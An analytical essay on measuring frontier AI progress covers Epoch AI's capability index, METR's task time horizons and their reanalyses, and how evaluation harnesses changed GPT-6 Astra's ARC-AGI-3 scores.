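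Fitting two lines doesn't prove that progress sped up, because Epoch chose where to split the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a tougher test on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can finish), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months of scores, then added another data point and repeated the test.

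On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. That test allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

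I find the exception informative mainly because the other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in those fields, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

In an earlier analysis, Ho and colleagues estimated that progress accelerated in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, with the yearly gain rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units on their scale. They also tested their method for detecting acceleration on simulated histories that contained none, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time. They recommend using the method to prompt further investigation.

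### From points to months

If the frontier moves 14 points a year, a gap of g points corresponds to 12 × g / 14 months. A developer 3.5 points behind is three months behind. Applying this to each developer's best model in Epoch AI's data of 1 September gives:

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
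| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

The scores are less precise than their decimals make them look. Kimi K3's 90% range extends about 2.5 points, or two months, in either direction, so the order of the middle four could easily be different. The table also depends on release schedules. Google's entry comes from Flash, its line of faster and cheaper models, because the company hadn't released a new Pro model since February. It has since released Gemini 4.

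A second way to measure a lag is to find when the frontier first reached the follower's score. The two methods can give different results. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. At a rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would instead be a lag of almost seven months.

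Two ways of measuring a model's lag in months give different results for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. It scored 151.0 in April 2026, 7.5 points below the record, which converts to six and a half months. Looking up when a model first passed 151 gives a lag of only five months, because that was when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the record from 150.3 to 153.1. This second method treats the two models as equals, although Kimi K2.6 scored two points lower.

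In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses a different scale, Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, to compare when models reached the same score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model, 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

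These lags grow by a day every day until the developer releases something better. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were published on 4 November, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December. The gap between the two developers is 111 days by these figures, but 84 if both lags are measured on the same day. Moonshot had released the model in October, before publishing the weights, so its lag at that point was even shorter. Raschka adds that the closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

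### Why the gap depends on the benchmark

Which of two developers is ahead can depend on the subject. Epoch also calculates its index for single subjects, adjusted to the same scale as the general index. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. If scores rise 14 points a year, OpenAI would be nearly two months ahead overall and two and a half months behind in software engineering. These estimates are rough because that rate comes from the general index, and software scores may rise at a different pace.

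Their successors also lead in different subjects. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the firm's composite of many tests. Astra beat Fable at building interactive 3D scenes and on a robotics test, while Fable did better on physics reasoning and factual knowledge. A composite with more robotics tests might have ranked Astra first.

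Estimates for open-weight models vary even more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a gap of five ECI points on 1 September, and its own fit to METR's data gives a lag of about 4.4 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity. That estimate came before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so timing could explain part of the difference from Raschka's three months.

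Whether a test is public or private also seems to matter. *How far behind are open models?* uses about 110 results from 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on the nine public tests, but eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Leaks and benchmark-targeted training would produce that pattern, since both help most on tests that developers can see. The pattern could also arise if the private tests cover subjects in which open models are weaker. With so few tests in each group, I would treat the difference as a warning that public scores may be inflated, not as a measure of how much.

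### What leaked scores do to the index

Combining many tests reduces the effect of a leak but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a model takes eight tests, all with difficulties close to its capability and slopes of 1 on the scale in the original paper. A leak raises its score on one test from 50% to 70%. Near 50%, each extra 0.1 units of capability adds about 2.5 percentage points to the expected score on every test. Spreading the 20 extra points over eight tests gives 2.5 points each, so the model's estimated capability rises by 0.1 units. One unit is about 24 ECI points, so the leak adds about 2.4 ECI points, or two months of apparent progress. Steeper slopes would make the effect smaller, and leaks in several tests would add up.

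If the leak had helped every model equally, it would mostly have lowered the test's estimated difficulty and barely changed the models' ranking.

A leak can also raise the estimates of models that never took the leaked test. In the earlier example, suppose Middle would have scored 73% on the easy test, but a leak raised its score to 88%. Without the leak, Middle's estimated capability would have been 1, the hard test's difficulty 3 and New's capability 3. With the leak, all three are one unit higher. The real index links models through many scores, so a single inflated score matters much less. But older tests help connect early models to recent ones, and they have had the most time to leak. If later models gained more from those leaks than earlier ones did, the index would overstate long-run progress.

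Some scores come from developers' own reports, and developers may leave out the unflattering ones. Epoch AI counters this by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores. Epoch also mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models. If so, the real gap between open and closed models is wider than the index shows.

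### One ability or several

A single number predicts scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. However, the errors differed by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

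Greg Burnham had found the same thing in almost the same data with principal component analysis, a method for finding the main ways test-takers differ. Two components explained most of the variation. The first was roughly the general capability that the ECI measures. He called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models at the time.

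Adding people to the comparison makes it harder to use one scale. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single capability number can't account for both patterns. A four-axis version of the index from the end of August 2026 therefore gives every model and group of people four ability scores: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work (long tasks with many steps) and old-fashioned question answering. It predicts scores that were left out of the fit far better than a one-axis version.

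In that version, the best models ranked above every human group in scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. They were roughly level with a skilled generalist in agentic work. In abstract reasoning, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. These results predate GPT-6 Astra.

The four axes are based on sparse data, with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated runs of the program produced different axes until the researchers added two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new models in a series tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four runs out of ten put the human groups in different places. I think there is good evidence that comparing models with people takes more than one scale, but much weaker evidence that it takes exactly four.

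The ECI scale has no maximum and no mark for human level, so it can show which developer is ahead but not how far the leader is from general-purpose capability.

### Are the points equal steps?

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear: in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The trouble is that this equality comes from the choice of curve. Let K = e^C be a new measure of capability and M = e^D a new measure of difficulty. The original formula then becomes

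expected score = K^α / (K^α + M^α)

C and K give the same predictions, so no benchmark result could favour one over the other. But when C rises in a straight line, K rises exponentially. In the three-model example, the step from Old to Middle is the bigger one on C, at 3 units against 2 for Middle to New. On K, the step from Middle to New is almost seven times as big as the step from Old to Middle.

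The S-shaped curve is standard and fits most benchmarks well, but other curves may fit about as well. The index also assumes that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Faulty tests such as SWE-bench Verified break that assumption, because their real curves level off well below 100%.

The same doubt applies to the acceleration of 2024. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, and many of them test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that reasoning models do especially well. These new tests could have stretched the upper part of the scale, making steady progress look faster. They can't easily explain the whole change, because reasoning models also moved ahead of other models released at the same time. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, while the best non-reasoning model had reached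 only 137.6 by the end of February 2025. Stretching the scale can't reverse that order, though a different choice of tests might have narrowed the gap.

For the same reason, lags measured in days are safer than gaps measured in points. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 93 days before 3 December, whatever units the score is in. But claims about the size of an advance depend on the scale, as does the finding that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. On Epoch's scale, the 16-point advance from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was smaller than the 20-point advance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, but it could be larger on a scale that grows exponentially with Epoch's.

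## How long a task can a system finish?

METR's time horizon rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured as the time a skilled person needs for them. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. This ties the measure to human performance, whereas Epoch AI's index has no mark for human level.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, though people often mistake it for how long a model can work on its own. It adds that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might need only half an hour for a task that takes a person two hours. An agent that ran all night without finishing anything difficult could still have a short horizon. Completing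 many small tasks doesn't lengthen the horizon either. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up.

### From stopwatch to curve

METR introduced the method in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

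METR first times skilled people, who have about five years of experience on average and are paid for the work, as they do the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. The original suite drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it used researchers' estimates.

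Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR fits this curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response curve again, except that difficulty comes from the stopwatch instead of from the models' own results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives

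80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose a model passes 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of passing fall from 4 to 1 to 1 to 4, a sixteenfold drop, as the human time rises sixteenfold, so the slope β is 1. The odds are then h / t, where t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon. The odds are 4 at 30 minutes, so the 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The same curve predicts success on 67% of one-hour tasks and 6% of 30-hour tasks.

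Real results don't lie exactly on a curve, so a computer searches for the values of h and β that make the whole record of passes and failures most likely. Similar tasks get less weight, so a family of 16 related tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Many employers would want a success rate higher than 80%, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

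A system can succeed every time on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR, which then put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, looked at the model's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a particular two-hour job to hand over would learn more from a few trial runs than from the horizon.

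### From seven months to 3.6

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

Early evidence hinted at a faster pace. o3 lay above the trend line, and in August 2025 ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year and 185 days for 2024 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. When METR released its larger suite of 228 tasks in January 2026, the long-run doubling time stayed at seven months, but the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

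Part of that fall came from the new task suite rather than faster progress. For the same models, the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

METR published its next version on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the horizon of frontier models now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows roughly tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

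| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4× |
| January 2026 | from 2019 | 197 days | 3.6× |
| January 2026 | from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| January 2026 | from 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 | frontier models | about 3.6 months | 10× |

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on how far back the trend line goes, so the first and last rows don't show that it halved during 2026. METR's January figure for models since 2024 was already shorter than 3.6 months. For models since 2023, the January interval ran from 107 to 161 days, or about elevenfold to fivefold growth a year, and the new figure of about 110 days falls within it.

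Whether the horizon grows threefold or tenfold a year matters a lot for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended their own trend and expected the horizon to reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the horizon starts at 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would pass 167 hours in the spring of 2027, more than a year before mid-2028. This assumes that the trend continues at task lengths for which METR has very few measurements of how long people take.

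### Why one interval ran from 5 to 66 hours

The horizons below come with 95% intervals. The first five are from January 2026 and the last is from March.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
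| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 5 to 66 h |

In between, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January figures for the newer models are therefore a little high. The first estimate for Opus 4.5 was also different, at 4 hours 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with one of the method's creators, uses that figure in its introduction.

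In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. METR's task suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and the model was close to saturating it. No task takes over 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

METR calculates its intervals by redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random many times and fitting a new curve to each draw. If a draw leaves out several of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the curve may not fall to 50% within the suite's range of task lengths, and the horizon is then an extrapolation. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task.

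The model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, which makes this worse. Its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.6. At that β, passing 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50% would nearly double the 50% horizon, to almost 24 hours. With a β of 1, it would rise to only 18 hours. A 50% success rate on only 31 long tasks has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so luck in which long tasks METR had could easily halve or double the result.

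Later models were too capable for the task suite to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but failed to find one. METR judged that the model was roughly on trend, based partly on evidence from Anthropic.

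Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the tasks added in the November suite, which METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Astra's time horizon of a working week fits the trend quite well. Doubling Opus 4.6's 12 hours every 3.6 months for the seven months between the two models gives 46 hours. The 12-hour figure is so uncertain, however, that a match this close is partly luck.

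Informed forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. In mid-January, Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Astra's reported figure was already near 40 hours in September.

### How much the modelling matters

In a March 2026 research note, METR tested how far its results depend on choices that another analyst might reasonably have made differently. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model:

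| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| As published | 11 h 59 min |
| Treating every task under 15 minutes as a pass | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

Surprisingly, the second row shows that giving the model credit for easy tasks it had failed shortens its 50% horizon by a quarter. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there flatten the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. But the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours.

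The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of public machine-learning tasks that take eight hours each. These few tasks changed the headline result by 40%. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 passed every time. This could mean the task leaked into Opus 4.6's training data, but Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 also seems unusually good at this kind of optimisation work, which could explain the improvement.

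The human times may be the bigger problem. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. In data this noisy, the longest recorded times are more likely to be too high than too low, which lengthens the best models' measured horizons. METR is very uncertain how much to correct for this, and can't rule out a reduction of zero or of 60% for frontier models.

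At the current pace, these errors matter less for estimating when models reach a given horizon than for estimating a particular model's horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an estimate that is 40% too long puts a model less than three months ahead of its true place on the trend.

METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without that assumption. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks in this suite. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

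Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by hiding a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the results. The curves were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures, although many of the differences for individual systems were too small to be sure of. The revision changes the estimates most for GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

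This finding is more worrying for the longer tasks that METR is now adding. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond 30 hours. If there is another stretch where difficulty barely rises, between a week and a month, a slightly better model could go from finishing week-long tasks to finishing month-long ones, and the chart would show a huge advance.

Nguyen and Fithian also checked how much repeated attempts at the same task add. If the attempts were independent, a system would pass all of its attempts at a task or fail all of them in about 60% of cases, but this happened in 83%. Running a model eight times on one long task is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on eight different long tasks.

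The third reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), from 29 November, notes that METR discards failed human attempts when it calculates human times. On the two groups of longer tasks in the original suite, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. A task that one person finished in three hours and three others gave up on is probably harder than its three-hour time suggests. Accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%, the opposite direction from METR's correction for noise.

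People also differ a lot in speed. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Astra's 40-hour horizon could then be 17 or 92 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. This is because if all the human times are too long by a factor k, each horizon h becomes k × h and its logarithm becomes log k + log h, so the whole line moves up by log k and its slope stays the same. If a doubling time of 3.6 months changed by 10% either way, horizons would still grow eightfold to thirteenfold a year.

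An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend, and ErnestScribbler describes one he couldn't test. If METR's strongest people did the longest tasks, and were twice as fast as the people who did the short ones, a model measured as going from one hour to 16 hours (four doublings) would really have gone from one hour to 32 (five doublings). Progress would then be faster than the chart shows.

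For these reasons, the time horizon is better for tracking the frontier than for ranking developers. An interval that runs from half the estimate to double it represents 3.6 months of progress in each direction, which is more than the usual gap between the leading companies. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than their intervals suggest, because both models attempt the same tasks and an unusually easy set raises both results. But METR also skips some releases, and by the summer of 2026 it had published no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

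### Horizons for other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR applied the method to nine benchmarks in science, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Horizons were growing at roughly similar rates, close to the then-current doubling time of seven months, but their lengths varied widely. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A single model could have a horizon of days in one occupation and minutes in another, so "a working week" applies to METR's mix of software tasks, not to office work in general.

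Even within software, the measured growth rate depends on whose task times are used. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own suite. SWE-bench Verified's times are estimates of how long a programmer who knows the code well would need. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates fall especially far below an outsider's time on the easier tasks, which would exaggerate the difference in length between easy and hard tasks and make progress look faster.

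The shape of the curve is also chosen partly for convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compares it with a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. The two methods rank the models in nearly the same order and give similar horizons. But the paper treats those horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the choice of people and puzzles, rather than as constants of the model.

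The method hardly works for some kinds of tasks. When METR tried it on questions about videos, the time people needed barely predicted whether an AI would succeed. When the link is that weak, the fitted curve is almost flat, and the point where it crosses 50% means very little. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. These results suggest that human time is a good measure of difficulty for software tasks but may be a poor one for much other work, which is a serious limitation when assessing general-purpose capability.

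### Are the tasks anything like a job?

Researchers, engineers and executives have widely shared METR's chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes a common message behind their posts, that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge work. Critics object that METR's tasks are unlike that work because the tasks come with complete instructions and a program that checks the result, while most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and results that no program can grade.

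METR largely agrees, saying that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs and that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work. Its timings also come from people who are new to the task, as a freelancer or recent hire would be. On a small set of changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times. If that ratio held more widely, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to between two and eight hours of work by an experienced insider.

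METR makes a stronger case for its estimate of how fast task lengths are growing than for the lengths themselves. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison only partly tests whether the trend holds for real work. Kwa and colleagues don't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the mix of tasks needed to automate a software engineer's job.

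The November update is an attempt to cover more of that distance with open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models still do worse than people on these tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's own data that horizons on work inside those companies are far shorter than METR's trend implies.

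## How much does a score depend on how the test is run?

A language model needs a harness to play a game or fix a program. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions and tools, passes its actions to the test, and determines how much of the earlier conversation it can see. The tester also sets a budget, such as how much text the model may write. Changing the harness or the budget can give the same model a very different score.

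GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, are the clearest example. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran Astra on the 55 semi-private games with two harnesses. Its best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

### Astra's two scores

The Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every company's models. The model can carry forward any notes it writes, but it loses its private reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer built for long conversations. It preserves the private reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction, which condenses older parts of the conversation.

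ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
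| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness. More effort mostly made the runs cheaper, presumably because a model that understands a game finishes it sooner. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences such as 98.6% against 99.9% mean little. Each of the twelve runs also cost more than the $10,000 per-run maximum in ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*.

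The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, compared with about $13 per game for a human tester, before bonuses.

Astra could have scored 62.7% because it left games unfinished or because it wasted moves. The score falls with the square of the number of actions, so a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would get about 63%. But unfinished games seem to be the bigger problem. Across the public and semi-private games and all six effort levels, Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level with both harnesses. If ARC Prize ran all 80 games at every level, that is 35% of 480 combinations. Astra solved nearly everything with the Provider Adapter, so it probably left about two-thirds of the games unfinished with the Standard harness.

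According to ARC Prize, the Standard score shows how models compare when using the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter score shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize reports both scores, but believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that minimal interface. It writes of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

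OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement highlights the model's 99.9% score. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology site TNW, points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol got that score with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the same harness, which is the fair comparison and still a huge improvement.

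### Why neither rule is fair to every developer

Giving every model the same harness can put some at a disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a conversation. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support it.

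The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* includes a reply from ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet. He accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs.

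OpenAI's claim that Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was weaker than it looked, because the two models' scores came from different sets of games. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% was its official score. Sol's official score was 7.8%, and even with the official harness it did better on the public games (13.3%).

The opposite rule lets each developer use its best harness, so a score reflects the quality of both the model and the software around it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product.

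Outside companies can also build harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source one, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with it, presumably on the public games, since ARC Prize keeps the others private. TNW reports that Opus 5 also cleared every level with Nvidia's harness. Chollet excludes such harnesses because they might include knowledge of the benchmark. Still, these results make it hard to treat the gap between Opus 5's 30% and Astra's 99.9% as a measure of how far Anthropic is behind OpenAI.

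The choice of rule can change which developer comes first. Faisal reports scores with both harnesses for two newer models, and a Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's other score comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't name the harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Higher published score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not named) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% (Provider Adapter) |
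| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% (Provider Adapter) |

In the Standard column, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 11 points and Google by 31. In the other column, Anthropic trails OpenAI by two points and is almost level with Google. The scores in that column are higher, and so close to the maximum that they hardly separate the companies.

Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what frontier AI can do. Estimating how close a developer is to general-purpose capability requires both, because a score with the standard harness may be low if the harness lacks a feature that the developer has already built, while a high score with a tailored harness may depend on engineering that wouldn't help with other tasks.

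### Changing the harness but not the model

Most harness changes matter much less than the one in Astra's case. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models with three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, which earlier comparisons had rarely done. Switching harnesses typically changed the result on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, but so did running the same harness again.

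On a larger set of 447 tasks, comparisons between each pair of three harnesses on four models ruled out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve cases. The OpenCode harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't resume answers that hit the output limit. But on the 45 hard tasks, it led one of them by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A developer that tested only one model could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which harness is better.

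Dan and colleagues got a similar result on their repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. But both benchmarks are old, and strong models pass most of their tasks, which leaves little room for a better harness to help. Liu and Han's harnesses all kept or condensed the conversation history, so none of them took away the model's memory in the way OpenAI described.

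Harnesses matter more on some other tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings of the same models agreed across harnesses. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, the test of rerunning research code, but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. The estimate for web browsing is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58.

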